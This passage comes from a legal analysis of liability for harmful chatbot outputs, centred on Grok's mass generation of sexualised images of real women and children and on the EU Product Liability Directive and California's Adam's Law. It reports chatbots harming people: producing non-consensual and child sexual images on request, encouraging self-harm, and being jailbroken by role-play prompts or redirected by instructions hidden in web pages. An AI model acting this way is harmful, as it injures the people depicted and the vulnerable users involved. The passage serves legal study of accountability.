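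By 3 January Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". This does not prove that the company knew about the problem, because a chatbot can write an apology that nobody at the company approved. But the UK's online safety regulator contacted X on 5 January, so the company knew by then at the latest.

On 9 January Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, though the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). Critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, 2026). They had a point, because a paywall reduces the number of people making requests but doesn't make the model refuse any of those requests.

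On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this time the measures covered subscribers too. The company also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

Grok's sexualised outputs fell sharply but did not stop. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire, compared with under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Much of that fall probably came before the new measures, so the paywall, unannounced changes or waning interest may explain it. Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, and the app was reportedly still producing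 undressed images of real people after 14 January (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3.0 million in total (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). It also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000.

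For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on the total is about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it relies on only 101 cases, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins account for sampling error but not for misclassified images. Judging age from a picture is hard, and 30 wrong decisions would change the estimate for children by about 7,000. It is also impossible to tell from a count of sexualised images how many of the people in them had consented.

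The New York Times (2026) separately analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports the resulting estimate as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

### When the user simply asks

Loesel's argument from probability concerns outputs that occur despite a company's efforts to prevent them. It does not fit Grok, which was doing what users asked. A random sample of three Grok images from those eleven days would have had a 96% chance of including a sexualised one, and a sample of about 600 would have had a 95% chance of including a sexualised image of a child.

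xAI could fairly reply that those percentages depend on what users requested, which it could not know before the button appeared. What it could have found out is how often Grok complied. An employee could have uploaded a picture of a consenting colleague and typed the request. There was no need for a jailbreak, a three-week role-play or a statistical forecast.

So a rule worded like AB 1064's clearly applies here, even if it covers only behaviour to be expected in ordinary use. The case does not settle what such a rule should require when the failure rate is one in ten million.

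### What notice changes

Notice is information, such as a complaint or a test result, that makes a later harm of the same kind foreseeable to the company. Before May 2025, a plaintiff suing xAI would have had to argue that a reasonable developer would have tested how Grok responded to undressing requests. After the press reports, a plaintiff could argue that xAI should already have known that Grok complied with them. From 5 January 2026, xAI could hardly dispute that the harm was foreseeable.

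Earlier reports also change the care required under Learned Hand's formula. They replace a guess about the probability of harm with an observation, and they usually identify a less burdensome precaution. Refusing to edit photographs of real people into underwear is a much narrower task than making an image model safe in general, which is expensive and uncertain. If engineers need a fortnight to do it well, the company can disable the editing feature in the meantime.

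The harm from delay can be estimated. The nonprofit's estimate averages about 273,000 sexualised images a day, including 2,100 of children. At that rate, Grok would have produced more than a million in the four days between the regulator's approach and the paywall. By comparison, the burden of suspending the feature was four days without a tool that X did not have until December.

It seems a weak argument, after *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, for xAI to say that the May reports gave no warning about children because they concerned adult women. A model that digitally undresses a woman of 20 on request will probably do the same to a girl of 16 unless something checks her age, and the injury is of the same kind, though more serious.

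Notice can also concern one person. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had complained publicly by 5 January that users were sexualising her photographs, including one from her childhood. From then on, the company could have blocked edits of her face, a precaution as narrow as the correction Wolf River Electric wanted from Google.

Earlier reports do not turn negligence into strict liability, because a company that acts promptly on a report and still misses some images may have taken reasonable care. If knowledge makes companies liable, they may avoid looking for problems, so it matters that negligence law also covers what they should have known.

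### The private suits

St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January. Her lawyer called the company a public nuisance and its product not reasonably safe, which is close to the language of design defect. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, claiming that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, and by August it was asking the Texas court to let that case continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). The terms may decide where St. Clair can sue, but they could hardly decide that for a victim who never had an account.

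Other women have brought a proposed class action in California over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The federal judge declined to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A judge in California also let women suing xAI keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). These rulings are procedural and do not decide whether xAI was at fault.

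A third group is suing over images of minors. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee began the case in March 2026, and two more joined in July. One of them, still a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive (SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026)). Proving that he chose it for this reason would help her show causation as well as breach, because it suggests that stricter products would have blocked his requests.

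The same complaint makes that inference less secure because it names a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). The plaintiffs say the company trained the first version on data that included explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and later weakened stronger guardrails because users complained. xAI can argue that a determined abuser would have turned to such a model instead. Stability AI will find it hard to argue that stronger guardrails are impractical if it once had them.

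The most serious accusation came in August, in a further proposed class action alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then trains it on them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). That case would be about what xAI knew, and foreseeability would barely be in dispute, but no court has tested the claim.

### Blaming the user

xAI's public position is that responsibility lies with whoever types the request. In January X said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. It was xAI's first suit against a user, and Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was then facing suits that argued the opposite.

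The users are wrongdoers. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that had contacted X, noted that creating an intimate image of someone without consent, or asking for one, would be unlawful in the UK from 6 February. But under section 449 of the second Restatement, the users' guilt would not excuse xAI if it had carelessly failed to guard against such misuse.

The design evidence also counts against xAI. Users supplied a photograph and a few words, while xAI supplied the model that drew the body, a button that made editing easy, and a system that published the result automatically. It added the button seven months after the first reports. It later restricted what the Grok account would draw, which suggests that it had control all along. If xAI disputed that a safer design was feasible, the usual bar on evidence of later safety measures would not exclude this restriction.

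Musk offered a narrower defence on 14 January, saying that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. His statement is compatible with the nonprofit's estimate, which counted sexualised images and not only naked ones. It is harder to reconcile with a Wired report from a week earlier, which said that AI Forensics had examined 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app, and that almost a tenth appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity.

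Blaming users might help xAI more under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. If a court found that the user alone provided these images, the protection could apply no matter how foreseeable they were. A court seems unlikely to find this where the model created the harmful part of the image.

### What the regulators are investigating

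California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law, and two days later demanded that it stop creating and distributing the images. Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection law, as several states later did against OpenAI.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). One question is whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before it deployed Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A company can breach the duty to submit this assessment even if its system produces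 no harmful output.

X's own risk reports may be the best evidence against it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and the law covers both, though X might answer that Grok is a separate service. The investigation was still open in early December.

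The British case has moved slowly. Ofcom opened it on 12 January to decide whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and taken proportionate measures to prevent it. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they learn of it, so the Act covers both anticipating such content and responding to notice. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and had issued no provisional finding against X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

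The standalone Grok service produced the most explicit outputs, but Ofcom could not investigate it for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share or find through a search, not images that a chatbot makes for one person. The Act separately requires age checks for pornographic images. The UK's data protection regulator has fewer such limits and is examining whether xAI built adequate safeguards into Grok's development and use.

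Since 2 December the European Union has also had a direct ban, in Article 5 of its AI Act. It covers systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such material (Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026)). The reasonable-measures standard, which AB 1064 left out, lets a developer whose model fails once defend itself by showing what it did to prevent the failure.

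### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testing a safeguard normally means trying to defeat it. With child abuse images, a test that succeeds in producing one is a crime in many countries. British law prohibits possessing such images even if they are AI-generated. American federal law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three and promptly destroys or reports them, which might cover an accident but not a programme of tests. A developer may therefore have to foresee these outputs without being able to lawfully measure how often its model produces them.

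This is a real obstacle, but it explains little of what went wrong with Grok. By the nonprofit's estimate, more than 99% of the sexualised images were of adults, and a company can test for those with consenting volunteers. It can also use ordinary photographs to measure how well its software recognises children, then combine the two results. Suppose the software mistakes 5% of teenagers for adults, and the model complies with 80% of requests to undress people identified as adults. The company should then expect the model to comply with about 4% of requests to undress a teenager, and it can work this out without generating any such images. The estimate is rough, because the model might treat young faces differently, but it is easily good enough to show that a safeguard is missing.

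Any indirect test will miss some weaknesses, and the UK has tried to deal with this by banning tools built for abuse while letting authorised testers check models directly. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. A general-purpose model like Grok would not normally count, but a version retrained for that purpose would. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment allowing ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such material.

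Authorisation removes the best excuse for not testing, but it does not require anyone to test. The children's charity NSPCC objected for that reason and wanted testing to be mandatory. Negligence law might still give companies some reason to test, since a jury could ask why a company that was free to seek permission never did. A small developer could answer that it cannot afford the trained staff and secure systems needed to handle this material safely. That answer would be much less convincing from a company with tens of millions of users.

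## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by their defective products, so people in the EU will soon be able to claim compensation for some AI harms without proving negligence. In a negligence case against xAI, by contrast, a jury could ask why the company never sought permission to test Grok. The directive replaces one from 1985, and its definition of a product now expressly includes software. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in the law's final draft, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software includes AI systems that people use over the internet, and the developer of such a system counts as its manufacturer.

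### Which countries and products it covers

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Many will miss that date. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three product liability lawyers, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In a country that is late, a victim generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

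The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive. It is unclear which directive covers a chatbot that a company launched in 2023 and has rebuilt several times since. Under recital 40, software that an update substantially modifies counts as newly released from the day of the update. Unless a product safety rule sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the company did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and alters or increases the danger. Replacing the underlying model will probably often qualify, but a company could argue that it had planned for new models from the start.

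### Products, services and information

Under recital 13, information is not a product, and a chatbot's answer looks a lot like information. The EU's Court of Justice took the same position under the old directive in *Krone*. A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. Mantrov explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* that the court held that harmful advice does not make the newspaper a defective product.

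The Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner thinks the same will hold for chatbots. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), a written opinion for the German parliament, he argues that a company will not be liable under the new rules if its chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and the user falls ill. The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, is more favourable to victims in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). It proposes asking whether the company gives people software to use as a tool or uses the software itself to deliver a service. On that test, a defective companion chatbot "would clearly qualify as a product". MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* mentions another way to avoid the result in *Krone*: treating the model as a component, like the traffic data in a navigation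 system.

Wagner and the institute may disagree less than it appears. A court could accept that the chatbot is a product and still hold that one wrong statement does not make it defective. A family could then sue over a missing age check but not over a wrong answer about a medicine's dose. Judge Conway drew roughly the same line in *Garcia*.

It seems more convincing, though, to treat a chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm as a property of the software. A newspaper carries a fixed text that somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot composes its text by running a program, and recital 13 includes software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". Wagner also defends the exclusion by arguing that product liability is a poor tool for balancing free expression against personal rights. That is a good reason to exclude defamation, but a much weaker reason to exclude cases where a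 chatbot has persuaded a child to self-harm. The Court of Justice will have to decide whether the exclusion covers such cases.

### What makes a product defective

Article 7 treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. Judges must consider what the public may expect rather than what the victim hoped for. They take all the circumstances into account, including the needs of the product's intended users. The directive does not require a claimant to identify a safer alternative design, although many American states do.

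Under the directive, foreseeability mainly concerns how people use the product. Judges must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which under recital 31 includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. This easily covers a teenager who starts confiding in a homework chatbot. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit would protect a developer much less under the directive.

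Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a similar term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A jailbreak fits this definition more easily, because the misuse does not have to be reasonable. But the Act uses the term mainly to specify which risks providers of high-risk systems must assess, and the definition gives an injured person no claim for compensation.

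Article 7 does not require the manufacturer to have foreseen the harm. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose that a chatbot, after three weeks of role-play as a desert explorer, persuades a diabetic boy to throw away his insulin to lighten the load. The company would be liable for the resulting harm if role-play is a foreseeable use and the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to talk children out of taking their medicine. This would be so even if nobody had imagined such an incident. The directive is therefore stricter than the rule in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, under which a defendant is liable only if it could have foreseen that kind of harm.

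Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Most chatbots do not strictly learn from their users, since their weights stay the same between updates, but their stored memories of earlier conversations change what they write. The recital is the closest answer in EU law to Loesel's argument from probability, because it does not excuse a company for harm on the grounds that the product it chose to sell is unpredictable.

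A weakness in cybersecurity can also make a product defective. An assistant that obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page is a fairly clear example. A user jailbreaking a chatbot is less obviously a cybersecurity problem, though a court could still find that the public is entitled to expect better safeguards. If it did, Article 13 would prevent the company from reducing its liability by blaming an attacker who injured someone else. A bystander could recover the full loss from the developer, but might recover only part of it under California's 1986 statute. The company can still reduce or escape liability if the injured person was at fault.

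The directive does not specify how rare failures must be, and a product can be safe enough without being perfectly safe. For example, OpenAI measured one unsafe reply about self-harm in 27,000, and a judge would have to decide whether the public is entitled to a lower rate. A safer competing product would be relevant evidence, but under Article 7 a court cannot find a defect solely because a better product exists.

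Wagner stresses that courts judge a product as of its release, so a safety technique invented later does not make it defective. This rule protects a kettle manufacturer more than a chatbot operator, because if a manufacturer keeps control of its product after release, the relevant moment is when that control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs its model on its own servers cannot rely on the standard that applied at launch.

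### How Article 10 helps the claimant

The claimant bears the burden of proof but usually knows much less about the product than its maker does. Article 10 eases that burden with five presumptions, each of which the company may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
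| An obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The product is defective, the defect caused the damage, or both |

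#### Disclosure and safety rules

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. In a chatbot case, the useful documents would be conversation logs, test results and records of earlier failures. According to recital 42, the company may have to compile existing evidence into a new document, but it probably would not have to run new experiments. A company that never measured its failure rate would thus have little to disclose, but the lack of data would help the claimant argue that proof was excessively difficult.

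The presumption about safety rules could matter in cases like those against xAI. A victim who suffered a psychiatric injury could argue that a product is presumptively defective if it breaches the AI Act's new ban concerning non-consensual intimate images. Wagner notes that the directive's drafting is inconsistent. A product that lacks the safety the law requires is defective under Article 7, but only presumed defective under Article 10, which lets the company prove otherwise. He expects the Court of Justice to resolve the inconsistency.

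#### When an answer is an obvious malfunction

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. No court has yet applied the idea to a chatbot under the new directive, so what follows is interpretation.

The clearest case of an obvious malfunction would be a chatbot urging a child to hurt herself when she asks for help with fractions. She used the chatbot in an ordinary way, and nobody would defend the answer. The reply should count as a malfunction even though such replies are extremely rare and the model generates its words partly at random. A bottler also knows that a tiny share of its bottles will burst, without knowing which, and an exploding bottle is still an obvious malfunction.

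The claim gets weaker as the reader needs more context to see what went wrong. The last reply that Sewell Setzer received, for example, looks harmless on its own. The claim is also weak if only a doctor would notice that medical advice is wrong. An answer obtained with an elaborate jailbreak will rarely qualify, because recital 46 ties foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But a simple jailbreak that teenagers share at school might well be both lawful and predictable.

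Companies will probably point out that recital 46 describes malfunctions whose existence is "undisputed". Taken literally, this would let a company defeat the presumption just by disputing that a malfunction occurred, so a sensible court would ask whether the dispute was reasonable. The presumption also establishes only the defect. The claimant must already have shown that the malfunction caused the damage, which matters greatly in suicide cases.

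#### Technical difficulty and causation

Many claimants will probably rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, whereas national courts often require a high degree of probability. If parents ran their son's last messages through the same model 1,000 times and 200 of the replies encouraged self-harm, this would be good evidence that a defect is likely, although it would not settle what safety the public may expect.

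Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who represents companies, accepted at a German parliamentary hearing in April that claimants need some help because they cannot look inside an AI system. But he warned that the presumptions may be very hard to rebut, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026). His example was a hip implant that fails in a patient who has been show-jumping or running marathons. The Finnish and Swedish drafts would help claimants further by omitting the word "excessive". Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this, because states may depart from its rules only where it permits.

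Causation may remain the hardest part of a claim. The European Law Institute notes that causation can be difficult to establish if an output only prompts a person to make a decision that leads to harm. According to recital 47, the presumption for typical damage relies mainly on similar cases, and courts have decided hardly any about chatbots. The presumption should become more useful as judgments accumulate.

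### The development-risk defence

The development-risk defence in Article 11 lets a company escape liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the objective scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. A company therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it had no safety researchers or that none of its competitors tested for the problem. The defence might still apply if a rival had found the weakness and kept it secret, since that knowledge was arguably not accessible.

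The defence concerns ignorance of a danger, so it does not protect a company that knew of the danger but could not predict when harm would occur. Germany's highest civil court reached this result under the old rules in a case about a burst mineral-water bottle. Bottlers knew that some bottles had tiny cracks, although they could not find every one. Wagner cites the decision for the rule that the defence does not cover manufacturing defects. Harmful chatbot outputs are usually closer to design defects, but the reasoning applies well to them too. A developer that knows its model sometimes encourages self-harm cannot invoke the defence by showing that it could not predict in which conversations this would happen.

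#### A known class of attack

Suppose researchers have published several role-play prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and an attacker invents another and uses the model's answer to injure someone. The Article 11 defence should fail, because the weakness was discoverable before the new prompt existed. It should fail even if no developer knows how to fix the weakness, because the defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on whether it could be fixed.

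The developer's better argument is that the model was not defective, because the public is not entitled to expect a model to resist every expert attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak would support this argument. The argument would be much less persuasive if the attack relied on a published vulnerability.

#### A truly new attack

Suppose that in February an attacker injures someone by using an unsuspected kind of input to switch off a model's safeguards, and that a researcher discovers this kind of input only in March. The developer has a real chance of succeeding with the defence. The claimant would reply that the defect was the model's general tendency to give dangerous instructions when its training fails, and that everyone had known about this for years. That description seems too broad, because it would deny language model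 developers the defence in almost every such case. But a claimant could fairly point to a more specific defect, such as the lack of any filter on the model's replies.

An injury in June would be different because the developer can still update the model. Its ignorance has to last as long as it keeps that control, and the March publication ended that ignorance. The directive provides no grace period for a repair. Article 11 mentions the date of release *or* the period of control, so a company might claim the right to choose the earlier date. However, Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading.

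A related defence covers defects that arise after release, unless they come from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under recital 51, companies have no duty to supply updates, but they may have to pay for harm that results from not supplying them. A developer that publishes its model's weights can more easily argue that it no longer controls other people's copies. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

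#### National exceptions

Article 18 lets member states withhold the development-risk defence. They may keep existing exclusions, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. Finland plans to keep its long-standing exclusion, according to Lanphear and colleagues, so a developer could be liable there even for a truly new attack. Germany excludes only certain genetically engineered products, and Hungary limits the defence for medicines. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used the defence successfully, so these differences may matter less than they seem to.

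### Which losses count

The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health, but not ordinary distress. The company must pay for resulting losses such as medical bills, lost income and funeral costs. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

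A European family in the position of Adam Raine's parents could therefore bring a claim. A woman whose photograph Grok had altered could do so only if she had suffered a recognised psychological injury. Mark Walters could not claim for damage to his reputation. Wolf River Electric could not claim for its lost contracts, and as a company it could not use the directive for any other loss either.

A company cannot limit a claim through its terms of use. If a defective model makes the operator's chatbot defective, the claimant can seek the full amount from either the operator or the developer, but the developer is not liable if it proves that the operator's design or instructions caused the defect. AB 1064, by contrast, would have bound only the operator.

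### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people with claims that product liability does not cover. According to Wagner, it would have given claimants suing under national tort law access to evidence and, linked to that access, presumptions about causation. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw it.

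The argument has since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers remain divided. One Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. The new product liability rules already cover exploding chargers and may well cover dangerous chatbots, but they leave out people whom an AI system defames, discriminates against or costs money. Those people must still rely mostly on national laws that often require proof of fault.

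## The American statutes and bills that followed AB 1064

California and New York have both passed laws against most of the harms that AB 1064 listed, but neither law uses the words "foreseeably capable". California's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against listed behaviours. New York's law defines an unsafe chatbot partly by what it writes to a child and does not mention foreseeability. Michigan's Senate began with a bill modelled on AB 1064 and later adopted a substitute.

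### SB 243 and the duty to have a protocol

Newsom signed SB 243 on the day he vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 regulates the precautions an operator takes, whereas AB 1064 would have regulated what the chatbot could do. An operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referrals to crisis services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that operators must also remind minors to take breaks and that they are talking to AI. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit images.

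Loesel's argument from probability does not apply to these rules, because an operator can follow them even if its chatbot later produces seriously harmful output. However, SB 243 does not require the protocol to meet any minimum standard of effectiveness. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which suggests that referrals alone may achieve little.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure on children and AI. In January 2026 it merged its measure with a rival one from OpenAI, but the two organizations later halted the campaign, leaving the subject to the legislature.

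### What Adam's Law requires before and after release

Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, an operator must assess a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must summarise the operator's tests for each "covered harm" and describe its methods. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. There are four covered harms:

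- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any child safety risk the assessment identified. Foreseeability therefore helps determine which risks the operator must address, and reasonableness determines how much it must do about them. The reasonableness standard restores a factor that AB 1064 left out, the burden of precautions (B in Learned Hand's formula).

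The duty to mitigate covers only risks that the operator identified, which weakens it. The act does not specify how many tests to run or what failure rate they must rule out, so an operator could run a small test, see no failures and record no risk. A prosecutor could reply that the act requires a "comprehensive" assessment, and that a company with millions of past conversations could have replayed some of them.

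Whatever the assessment finds, an operator that admits children must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, expressing romantic interest, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

The drafters also fixed two problems the industry coalition had found in AB 1064. The new list forbids only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and does not mention factual accuracy, so a chatbot may tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real. The drafters now define disordered eating by widely adopted clinical standards, which makes ordinary nutrition advice easier to defend.

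An earlier draft was clearer about what counts as a reasonable measure. It named model training, instructions to the model and real-time interventions, or other measures at least substantially equivalent to them, according to the drafting history in CalMatters (2026). Legislators deleted the examples, which gave operators more flexibility but removed a description of what a court would probably accept.

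Other rules are easier to obey. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the operator may turn on memory by default if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening. The time limits address the danger of long conversations with a timer, which works the same way every time and doesn't require anyone to predict the chatbot's replies.

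Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, which seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors without delaying the deletion, so on California's usual timetable those rules will end on 1 January 2027. Until July, neither statute would require break reminders for children or measures against sexually explicit images. The suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force.

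### The "unreasonable risk" duty that did not survive

An earlier version of SB 1119 contained a much more general rule, section 22610.5, which would have required operators to keep their chatbots from exposing minors to an "unreasonable risk" of any covered harm. Legislators removed it before the final vote, and Newsom signed the act without it.

Removing the general duty matters most for harms not on the list of 14. For example, a chatbot might persuade a diabetic boy during a role-play to throw away his insulin. The operator could argue that the chatbot neither encouraged self-harm nor tried to treat his illness. The general duty would have covered this case if a worthwhile precaution could have prevented the harm.

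The boy could still sue for negligence or a defective product, because the act preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Negligence law already forbids roughly the same unreasonable risks, so the deletion would mainly remove his claim under the act, which lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees.

### Penalties, family suits and audits

Under AB 1064, an operator could have owed $25,000 for a violation no matter how careful it had been. Adam's Law imposes civil penalties only for negligent or intentional violations, up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could lead to penalties of up to $50 million.

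A child who suffers actual harm can sue over a missing crisis protocol, unsafe default settings or a failure to take reasonable measures against the listed behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A poor risk assessment or a skipped audit is not enough on its own to sue under the act, although a poor assessment would be good evidence that the operator's measures were unreasonable. Legislators also removed an express right to punitive damages, but a plaintiff may still seek them under other law.

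Existing operators must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, presumably including Character Technologies, are exempt until 2032. The auditor checks whether the operator followed the act and describes how the operator tested its safeguards, but does not certify that harmful outputs are rare. The public sees only a high-level summary. The act contains two versions of the audit rules, and the choice between them depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury only if AB 1405 does not take effect by then.

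The reporting and record-keeping rules may help plaintiffs more than the audits will. Operators that admit children must let outsiders report incidents to them, and each report gives the operator notice of a risk. If an operator knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records should make it easier for a later plaintiff to prove what the operator knew.

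### New York's rule on outputs "at any point"

The January version of New York's S9051 (New York State Senate, *S. 9051*, 2026) was much harsher than what followed. It prohibited chatbot features that did anything on a list of banned behaviors "at any point during a chatbot-user interaction", and the list was so broad that a chatbot could not call itself "I". Injured people could sue developers as well as operators and seek punitive damages.

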